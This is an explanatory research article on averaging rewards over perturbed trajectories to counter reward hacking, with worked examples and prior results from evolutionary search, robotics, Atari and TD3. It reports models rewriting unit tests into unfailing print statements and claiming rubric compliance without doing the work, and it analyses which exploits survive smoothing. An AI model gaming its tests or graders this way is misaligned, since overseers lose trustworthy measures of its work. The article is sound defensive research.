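# Smoothing reward functions over perturbed trajectories as a defense against reward hacking

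## What is reward hacking, and how would smoothing the reward counter it?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The number is only a proxy for what the designers want, and training often raises it in ways that don't help them. This is called reward hacking. One proposed defense is to give each attempt the average score of many slightly altered copies of it. The proposal rests on a guess that undeserved scores tend to depend on exact details, while good work stays good after small changes.

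### Policies, rewards and advantages

The system in training is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or *state*. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. For a language model, it is the prompt and the tokens the model writes. The *true reward* is how good the behavior is by the standard the designers intend. They can rarely compute it, so they train the policy on a *proxy reward* R(τ) that a machine can compute. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is low total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. A designer would pick average speed because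 higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving.

For language models, the proxy is usually a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human or AI preferences to score answers. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) describes the standard method, which fits the network to many comparisons between pairs of answers. A logistic function converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. A *verifier* runs a mechanical check, typically executing unit tests on code or comparing the letter a model picked with the answer key (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

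Raw scores say little without a comparison, since some prompts are easy and some are hard. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, therefore samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives each answer an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but skips the division. When all G answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

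Many set-ups also subtract a *KL penalty*, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually its own starting point. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The rationale is that proxies are most trustworthy on the kind of behavior their designers had in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing departures from the starting behavior can guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward, though their theory favors a different measure of distance from the usual one. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where training was already reducing the share of hacks, raising β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that the penalty can also fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.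 If a few trajectories carry enormous errors, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward by making those trajectories slightly more likely, which barely increases the divergence.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, but it does not correct errors in the proxy reward. Smoothing is meant to reduce those errors.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J*(π) its average true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

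J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′),

that is, if some change of policy looks like an improvement to the proxy and is a worsening in truth. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that pays for attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is safe, at least while the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms. Once a policy may randomize freely, hardly anything is safe: the only unhackable pairs left are those in which one reward is constant or both rank all policies alike.

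That makes the definition very strict. Laidlaw and colleagues object that it rules out nearly every proxy anyone would use. Under their own definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model rewarded only for the format of its answers reached a format rate of 0.97, while its math accuracy rose about a third as much as it did under a correct verifier. This proxy is hackable under Skalse's definition, but no hacking occurred under Laidlaw's because accuracy ended higher than it began.

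A recent example from language-model training is harder to dispute. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for code that passed every unit test. As a deliberate stress test, they also gave the models write access to the test function, without prompting them to use it. In about the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, mostly without success because the new tests contained checks that their own code failed. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems and received little reward. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, now replacing the checks with print statements that cannot fail, and this behavior dominated the rest of training. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds.

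Smoothing might counter a *brittle exploit*, which stops working when the trajectory changes slightly, but not a *broad exploit*, which keeps working. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models in training against a grading rubric increasingly claimed that their answers satisfied it while omitting the required derivation, and that the judge could award high scores for the claim. This exploit looks broad because rewording the claim would not remove it.

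### The gold-model test

To show that a defense works, an experimenter needs the true reward or something close to it. The usual substitute is a *gold model*, a stronger reward model whose scores are treated as the true reward. The gold model labels a set of comparisons, and the experimenter trains a weaker proxy reward model on those labels. The experimenter then trains a policy on the proxy and scores the policy with the gold model at intervals. The best-known results of this kind come from Gao and colleagues in 2023. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that one curve in their plot shows the score from the reward model being optimized, another shows the score from the held-out reference model, and the gap between them is the amount of overoptimization.

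Human raters can replace the gold model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), raters judged that a policy trained with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, had improved by step 79 and declined severely by step 158, while its proxy reward rose throughout. For tasks with verifiers, a stronger verifier can play this role by labeling the training answers for measurement only, as in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026). Proxy reward and true quality can diverge widely. In the GRPO runs of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

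The test can miss broad exploits that work on both the proxy and the gold model, which is relevant to smoothing. If both models overrate long answers in the same way, no gap will appear between their scores when a policy learns to pad, so the padding can look like real improvement.

### The smoothed reward

Let K(·|τ) be the *perturbation kernel*, the rule that says how a trajectory is to change at random. The *smoothed reward* is the average proxy reward over the copies it produces:

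S R(τ) = E[R(τ′)], with τ′ drawn from K(·|τ)

The kernel might add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in a robot's recorded motions, or delete each token of an answer with 5% probability. The typical size of the changes is called the *noise scale*. The construction comes from *randomized smoothing*, a technique for protecting classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs, and it provably limits how fast the average can change.

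To see what the averaging does, suppose a trajectory is a single number and the proxy reward R has two Gaussian bumps, far apart. Good behavior corresponds to a bump of height 1 and width 1, and an exploit corresponds to a spike of height 3 and width 0.05. A policy that maximizes R chooses the exploit. Averaging over Gaussian noise of scale σ widens a bump of width w and multiplies its height by w/√(w² + σ²).

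| Noise scale σ | Smoothed height of the hill | Smoothed height of the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The smoothed hill becomes higher than the smoothed spike just above σ = 0.14. At σ = 0.2, the hill has lost 2% of its height and the spike has lost three quarters. This works only because the spike is narrow. At the same noise scale, an exploit of height 3 and width 1 would keep a height of 2.94, well above the hill. Choosing a good σ without knowing the widths is a separate problem.

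Averaging also spreads the spike's reward to nearby points. A point 0.2 away from the top of the spike used to receive a reward of 0.001 and now receives 0.45. The exploit yields less reward than before, but it covers a wider area, and the reward will slope upward toward it from where a nearby policy starts.

### One training step

With GRPO, a step of training on the smoothed reward would go like this:

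1. Sample G answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Draw m perturbed copies of each answer from K.
3. Score all G × m copies with the reward model or verifier.
4. Average the m scores belonging to each answer, which gives an estimate of S R.
5. Compute the G advantages from these averages.
6. Update the policy on the original answers, with the KL penalty if there is one.

The damaged copies are used only for scoring, so the policy never learns to write them. The extra compute goes into scoring, since eight answers with eight copies each take 64 scoring calls instead of 8.

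To apply step 5 to the example, suppose a group of four has two answers on top of the hill, one on top of the spike and one on flat ground with reward 0, and the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing. Under the raw reward, the exploit gets an advantage of +1.75 and the two good answers get −0.25 each, so training makes the good answers less likely. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 changes the advantages to +0.31 for each good answer, +0.06 for the exploit and −0.67 for the worthless one. This is a large improvement, but the exploit is still slightly above average in this group and becomes a little more likely. Its advantage becomes negative only when good answers make up most of what the policy samples.

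Those figures are based on an exact average. A single perturbed copy of the spike earns a reward close to 3 if the noise is small and close to 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 1. An average over eight copies still has a standard error of 0.36, larger than the 0.25 gap between the hill and the spike, so the exploit would score higher than the hill on a fair share of individual steps, and its lower average would show only over many steps.

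Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small differences that smoothing introduces. If the perturbations shrink every reward in a group by the same factor, the division cancels the effect, but it doesn't cancel differences in how much each reward shrinks. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct and a verifier gives each of them 1. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from that group. After smoothing, the average rewards might range from 0.90 to 0.95, and the division scales these small differences up to advantages of the usual size. The policy then learns an unintended preference for the correct answers that best withstand random perturbations.

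### Editing the record or disturbing the run

The steps above edit a finished trajectory and score it again. A different procedure perturbs the actions during the attempt and lets the environment respond. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) defines the smoothed value of an action as the expected return when the system takes a random action near it and everything afterwards follows from that action. *CROP* (2021) and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead add noise to what the policy observes at each step. Both aim to certify that a policy's return holds up under disturbance, and neither uses the average to prevent reward hacking.

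Editing the record tests whether the score depends on exact details, while disturbing the run tests whether the behavior does. Disturbing the run will therefore also lower the score of legitimate behavior that needs precision, such as walking a tightrope, even if the original score was correct. Suppose a simulated robot gains distance by exploiting a physics bug that needs exact timing. Noise in its actions would spoil the exploit, but small edits to the log afterwards might not change the recorded distance or the score. With text, editing a finished answer leaves every later token unchanged, whereas a model that encounters a changed token while still writing may correct the error. Disturbing the run also requires m new attempts, while editing requires only m new scores.

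### Other things to perturb

Much of the evidence about smoothing comes from experiments that perturbed something other than the trajectory, so the results may not apply when the trajectory is perturbed.

Some methods add noise to the policy's weights, which changes its behavior everywhere. Others perturb the reward model and leave the answer unchanged, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) objects to averaging over random dropout in a reward model, which switches off a random part of its weights, because the average is just another fixed reward function that a policy can hack. The same algebra applies to the smoothed reward S R. Skalse's theorem supports the objection, because it also covers a smoothed reward if one treats a whole answer as a single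 action. Smoothing therefore cannot make a proxy unhackable in the strict sense, but only change which behavior the proxy overrates and by how much.

A third option is to vary the task or the grading instructions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the grading rubric at each training step. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) holds a robot's trajectory fixed, rewords the instruction, and asks vision-language models to grade the robot's progress. For the most far-reaching kind of rewording, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same trajectory both a failing and a passing grade in 60.7% of cases. Smoothing is meant for rewards that jump like this, but here the jumps come from the wording of the goal, which the policy does not control.

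Two other kinds of averaging are easy to confuse with S R. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) averages eight votes by an AI judge on the same unaltered answer, which removes the judge's randomness but keeps its consistent mistakes. *ReDit* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the reward number itself. That noise averages to zero, so the expected objective is unchanged and still contains the spike.

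"Reward smoothing" also has an older meaning, smoothing over time. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that systems trained to predict rewards tend to miss a large reward that arrives at a single moment, so it spreads each reward over neighboring time steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does something comparable for text by penalizing a reward model for differences between its scores at adjacent tokens. *DreamSmooth*'s weights sum to one to preserve the episode's total reward, so an exploit worth 3 is still worth 3 after smoothing. This kind of smoothing therefore offers no protection against reward hacking, and it was never meant to.

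### What experiments have tested directly

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a policy on S R, the reward averaged over randomly perturbed copies of each trajectory, and checked whether reward hacking declines. Separate papers have used parts of this method. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) edits finished chains of reasoning and scores them again to diagnose weaknesses in models that grade reasoning step by step. *reWordBench* (2025) paraphrases answers and trains the reward model to give both versions similar scores, so the smoothing happens before the policy's training begins.

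The closest thing to a direct test uses images. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) fine-tune image generators against the reward model HPSv2. They replace the generated image's score with an estimate of the *lowest* score within a small distance of the image, which they get by moving the image one short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Their full method perturbs the generator's weights as well, but they also report an ablation with the image perturbation alone, for four fine-tuning algorithms on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two other reward models, ImageReward and PickScore, serve as gold models.

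| Fine-tuning algorithm | ImageReward, without → with image perturbation | PickScore, without → with image perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 0.126 → 0.182 | 20.67 → 20.82 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 → 0.453 | 20.35 → 21.22 |
| ReFL | 0.794 → 0.868 | 21.96 → 22.01 |
| DRTune | 0.842 → 0.878 | 21.91 → 21.83 |

Seven of the eight comparisons improve, most of them slightly, and one gets worse. This is encouraging for the general idea. But the HPSv2 score also rose in all four cases, by almost six points with AlignProp, so part of the gain may come from more effective training rather than fewer exploits.

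The lowest score nearby can also be far below the average score nearby. In the hill-and-spike example, the lowest reward within 0.2 of the top of the spike is 0.001, while the average under noise of scale 0.2 is 0.73. The hill gets 0.98 either way. A worst-case search lowers the score of a narrow exploit far more than random noise does, so Kim and Sim's results probably overstate how well S R would work. Their search also needs a reward with a gradient, which unit tests do not have, while random averaging works with any scorer. They explain that they chose the single step for efficiency and suggest that Gaussian averaging might improve robustness. They leave for future work the extension to algorithms like PPO, where scoring is separate from the update.

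## Did random perturbation stop exploits in earlier machine learning?

Random perturbation stopped exploits in several cases, most clearly where an exploit required the system to do exactly the same thing every time. Since the 1990s, researchers have added noise to candidate designs, robot simulators, game controls and learned value estimates. Scoring candidate designs under noise has the same mathematical form as the smoothed reward S R. The other methods perturbed the run itself or a learned value estimate, so they support reward smoothing only by analogy.

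### Sharp peaks in evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a *fitness function*, and builds the next generation from the high scorers. The best-scoring candidate may be useless in practice if a small disturbance ruins it, such as a slight error in machining a part. Tsutsui and Ghosh (1997) addressed this problem in *Genetic algorithms with a robust solution searching scheme* by randomly perturbing each candidate's features while scoring it. This made the algorithm less likely to select sharp peaks, which they called brittle solutions. They demonstrated the scheme on functions of one and two variables with both broad and sharp peaks, like the hill and the spike in the previous section.

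Jin and Branke (2005) explain in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* that selecting candidates on a single noisy score each is equivalent to optimizing their average fitness under the noise, if the population is infinitely large and selection is proportional to fitness. The errors cancel because the population contains many similar candidates. A policy that samples many similar answers over a long training run should get some of the same benefit, even with one perturbed copy per answer.

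Jin and Branke also describe drawbacks of averaging over several noisy copies of each candidate. It takes extra evaluations, and the most robust solution usually scores below the highest peak. An average can also hide variance, because very good and very bad neighbors cancel out. In reward hacking, averaging would therefore favor an exploit with a large enough reward. If an exploit earns 3 under 40% of perturbations and 0 under the rest, its smoothed reward is 1.2, which still beats a good answer that always earns 1. For this reason, some researchers treat the variance as a separate objective.

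### Robot controllers that relied on their simulator

Evolving a robot's controller on the real machine is slow, so researchers in the 1990s wanted to use simulators. But a controller could score well in a simulator by relying on features that the real world lacks. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding noise to the simulator would help. They evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about six centimeters across. They simulated its sensors and motors with no noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, or with twice that amount. They ran the evolutionary algorithm five times at each noise level on each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, and then loaded the controllers onto the real robot.

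They marked each controller out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behavior matched. The averages were:

| Simulator noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective marks on five controllers per cell, so the small differences mean little, and the individual failures are more informative. The obstacle task rewarded fast, straight driving. One controller evolved without noise scored well by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which kept it circling the simulated room. It was blind on one side, but that never mattered on this circuit. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it left the circuit and hit obstacles.

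Too much noise led to a different exploit. One lamp-seeking controller, evolved with double noise, used two light sensors that were both only just lit when the robot faced the lamp. In simulation, the noise occasionally pushed both readings over a threshold at once, which drove the robot forward. The real robot's sensors were less noisy, so it mostly jittered from side to side. A policy trained on S R could fail similarly. Smoothing spreads an exploit's reward to nearby trajectories, so the policy could be rewarded for a trajectory that scores well only when perturbed.

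Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that controllers could exploit the extra noise because it was the same in every trial. He divided a simulator into the interactions the behavior needs, which the designer models, and everything else, which the designer has to fill in arbitrarily. His method randomly changes the arbitrary parts between trials. A controller's fitness is its average over several trials, so one that relies on an arbitrary detail does well in some trials and badly in others, and scores lower overall than one that ignores the detail. The modeled parts also vary between trials, but only by about as much as the designer expects the model to be wrong.

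In one test, a Khepera robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on one side, and had to turn toward that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator represented the maze as two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the simulator moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall, which left a solid wall behind it where the real maze had an opening. When the robot's sensors detected that part of the wall, the simulator returned high, low or random readings, depending on the trial. It also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 cm, the stem length between 40 and 60 cm, and the starting direction by up to 22.5 degrees either way. Jakobi reports that controllers that did reliably well in this crude simulator behaved very robustly on the real robot. He reports the same for a second robot, which had to tell a triangle from a square by sight.

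The method perturbs the task rather than the recorded trajectory. Its main drawback is the effort it requires from the designer, since Jakobi considers finding all the arbitrary parts the hardest step. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

### Memorized action sequences in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test for reinforcement learning, runs games written for the Atari 2600 console. In its original version, almost every game started in the same state each time and responded identically to the same inputs. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of joystick movements, without learning to react to the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a record of everything it has tried, replays the best sequence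 found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every time step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability ς and repeats the previous one:

executed action = the new action with probability 1 − ς, or the previously executed action with probability ς

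With ς, the probability that the game repeats the previous action, set to 0.25, a change of action takes effect a third of a frame late on average, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. This delay hardly matters to an agent that watches the screen, but a memorized script may need every change to happen on the right frame. The chance that 100 changes are all on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, about 3 in 10 trillion.

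Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two ordinary learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), with and without sticky actions. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen, while Sarsa(λ) uses a simpler linear formula and hand-designed features. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training, which ran for 50 million frames.

| Game | The Brute, without → with | Sarsa(λ), without → with | DQN, without → with |
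|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

This is the clearest success in the early literature. With the noise added, the Brute went from first place to last on Asterix and Space Invaders. DQN lost at most 11% on any game and gained slightly on two. Sarsa(λ) lost up to 19%, so the noise had some downside, though the scores also varied a good deal between runs.

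The kind of noise mattered. Starting each game after a random number of idle frames leaves the rest of the game deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones would disrupt memorized scripts but could also make a competent player fall off a ledge. With sticky actions, an agent can allow for the possible delay, for example by releasing the joystick before reaching the edge.

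Sticky actions probably do nothing against broad exploits. Machado and colleagues mention that agents in some games can maximize their score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human would consider the goal. A loop like that doesn't usually depend on acting at exact frames.

### Narrow errors in a learned value function

The Brute exploited a real property of the game, whereas a policy trained with an *actor-critic* method can exploit errors in a learned score. This makes actor-critic methods a closer parallel to training against a reward model. The critic network learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The actor network is the policy, and training shifts it toward actions that the critic rates highly. If the critic overrates a narrow range of actions, training will shift the policy toward them.

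Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced an algorithm called TD3 with a countermeasure, *target policy smoothing*. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for each recorded action with a target, which is the reward r received plus the estimated value of the next state s′. TD3 adds noise to the action used in that second part:

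y = r + γ · min(Q₁′(s′, π′(s′) + ε), Q₂′(s′, π′(s′) + ε))

ε is drawn from N(0, 0.2) and clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5

Here γ discounts future reward, π′ is a slowly updated copy of the policy, and Q₁′ and Q₂′ are slowly updated copies of two separate critics. Each update draws one noise value per recorded step, and the averaging happens over many updates. Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates is a separate defense that counters their general tendency to overestimate.

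Fujimoto and colleagues removed one defense at a time and trained agents to move four simulated bodies. The table shows the return near the end of a million training steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
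| With neither, nor TD3's delayed policy updates | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| The same, plus smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

Removing smoothing lowered performance by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d, 6% on HalfCheetah and 1% on Ant. Only the Hopper drop looks clearly larger than the variation between runs. Removing the minimum lowered performance far more on three of the four tasks. Adding only smoothing to the basic algorithm improved performance on three tasks but lowered it on Hopper, where smoothing had mattered most in the full version.

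The experiment also measured returns rather than whether the critic had fewer narrow peaks, so the evidence for the stated mechanism is indirect. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes the technique as a guard against overfitting to narrow peaks. TD3 adds no noise when it updates the policy, so the policy is still trained to maximize the critic's raw estimate. Smoothing helps only by making that estimate smoother.

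*Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, published at the same conference, puts the smoothing into the function that the policy climbs. Its critic directly learns the smoothed action value introduced earlier, with Gaussian noise:

Q̃(s, a) = ∫ N(ã | a, Σ) Q(s, ã) dã

The noise here comes from the policy itself. A Gaussian policy picks a mean action and a covariance Σ and then samples an action, so Q̃ at the mean is exactly the policy's expected value. Nachum and colleagues prove that the derivative of Q̃ with respect to Σ is half its second derivative with respect to the action, which lets their algorithm, Smoothie, learn the noise scale as well as the mean. They compared Smoothie with an older algorithm, DDPG, on a toy problem with two peaks, starting both on the lower one. DDPG stayed there, while Smoothie increased its noise in the valley, crossed to the higher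 peak, and then reduced its noise almost to zero. On a simulated Hopper, Smoothie earned about twice DDPG's reward.

Nachum and colleagues designed their algorithm to improve optimization, but it also reduces the noise at the top of any peak, because the second derivative is negative there. If a policy were on the spike in the hill-and-spike example, its expected reward would rise from 0.73 to 2.79 as σ fell from 0.2 to 0.02. A policy that can set its own noise scale can therefore remove the smoothing exactly where an exploit is. A policy can't do this with the noise in TD3 or the stickiness in Atari, which are fixed from outside.

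### Where language models differ

The exploits that noise removed all needed exact control or exact repetition, and the noise usually modeled real variation. Factories have tolerances, sensors fluctuate, and no human player presses a button on the same frame every time. A design or controller that failed under such noise would have failed in use, so adding the noise brought the proxy reward closer to the true reward. Jakobi and colleagues could measure on the robot itself how much noise to add. TD3's noise relies on the fact that slightly different motor commands usually have slightly different effects, and does not model any particular disturbance.

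There is no such justification for text. Users receive an answer exactly as the model wrote it, so a program is no worse because deleting one character would break it. Changing a minus sign can make a correct proof wrong, and there is no natural rate of token edits to measure.

Many exploits by language models also don't need exact repetition. A model that has learned to replace a test's checks with print statements can do so in many wordings and on new problems. This hack took over in Wu and Tang's models even though they sampled their tokens at random throughout training, so it could tolerate that noise. The policy also partly controls this noise, as in Smoothie, because training can concentrate probability on a few tokens. A perturbation kernel applied from outside the policy would avoid this weakness, but it would still lack a natural noise scale.

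Jakobi's method may transfer better than adding noise to the answer. A trainer could change the test inputs, file names and other incidental details of a programming task between attempts, since a correct program should not depend on them. This would perturb the task instead of the trajectory, and the trainer would still have to find every detail that a policy might exploit.

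## What does randomized smoothing guarantee about a reward?

Randomized smoothing guarantees that a small change to a trajectory can raise its smoothed reward by only a limited amount. The guarantee holds for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, however erratic. But it puts almost no limit on what a policy can gain by changing its behavior a lot, and it does not show that a high smoothed reward is deserved.

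Researchers first proved such guarantees for image classifiers, which can mislabel a photo after pixel changes too small for people to notice. A brittle exploit depends on the same kind of sudden jump in the reward function's output.

### The theorem for classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier that labels an image by vote. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image x, applies f to each copy, and returns the most common label:

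smoothed label of x = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε follows N(0, σ²I)

Here N(0, σ²I) means independent noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed label stays the same under every change to x that is shorter than the certified radius:

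radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. If 90% of the copies get label A and 10% get label B, the radius is 1.28σ.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two classes. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. We know that f labels a fraction pA of the original cloud as A, but not which part. In the worst case for the defender, the region labeled A covers as little of the shifted cloud as possible. This region is made up of the points that are most likely under the original cloud relative to the shifted one, added in order until they cover pA of the original cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other region with the same share of the original cloud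 covers less of the shifted one. For two round Gaussian clouds of equal size, the order depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is a half-space, which is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image along the direction of the shift, so f still gives label A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ) of the shifted cloud. That share stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius in the formula when pB = 1 − pA.

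The bound is also tight. The classifier f could have this flat boundary, in which case its smoothed label would change just beyond the radius, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. Earlier proofs for the same method gave smaller radii.

Since nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower limit on pA with 99.9% confidence. If that limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. When all n copies agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 1.5σ for 100. With eight copies, the number in the earlier GRPO example, the limit is at most 0.42, so the procedure always abstains. A trainer doesn't need a certificate for every answer, because the theorem applies to the exact average whether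 or not anyone estimates it well, but the policy receives the eight-copy estimate, which can still change abruptly.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of the images, and both correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. At a radius of 3, the certified share fell to 12%. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

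Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may mislabel noisy ones. The theorem holds with or without this training. Similarly, a reward model's smoothed score would change slowly even if the model scored the perturbed copies of a trajectory almost at random, but we could then learn little from the score about the original trajectory.

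### The ceiling on gains from small changes

To apply the theorem to rewards, let the trajectory τ be a list of numbers, such as a robot's recorded joint angles, and let the proxy reward R(τ) lie between 0 and 1. Write g(τ) for the smoothed reward under Gaussian noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a second proof of the classifier theorem that covers this case directly. They show that Φ⁻¹(g) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, in three steps:

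1. The slope of g in a direction u is (1/σ) · E[R(τ + σX) · (X·u)], where X is standard normal noise. It is steep when R is high on one side of τ and low on the other.
2. Among all rewards with the same average p around τ, the steepest slope comes from paying the full reward of 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere. That slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve.
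3. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule, the two factors cancel, and Φ⁻¹(g) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

The bell curve peaks at about 0.399, so the slope of g is at most about 0.40/σ, and it can be that steep only where g is 0.5. The limit falls to 0.18/σ where g is 0.1 and to 0.03/σ where g is 0.01. A verifier's raw reward has no such limit, since it can jump from 0 to 1 between neighboring trajectories.

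Robustness research uses the theorem to find out how far an attacker can lower a score. For reward hacking, the other direction matters. If a trajectory has smoothed reward g, then after a change of length r its smoothed reward is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ)

| Smoothed reward before | r = 0.5σ | r = σ | r = 2σ | r = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
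| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Suppose an honest but poor attempt has a smoothed reward of 0.10, and an exploit with a raw reward of 1 lies at distance σ. Under the raw reward, switching to the exploit could gain the policy almost the full reward. Under the smoothed reward, the exploit is worth at most 0.39. This limit also applies to deserved gains, such as when an equally small correction to a robot's grip turns a failure into a success.
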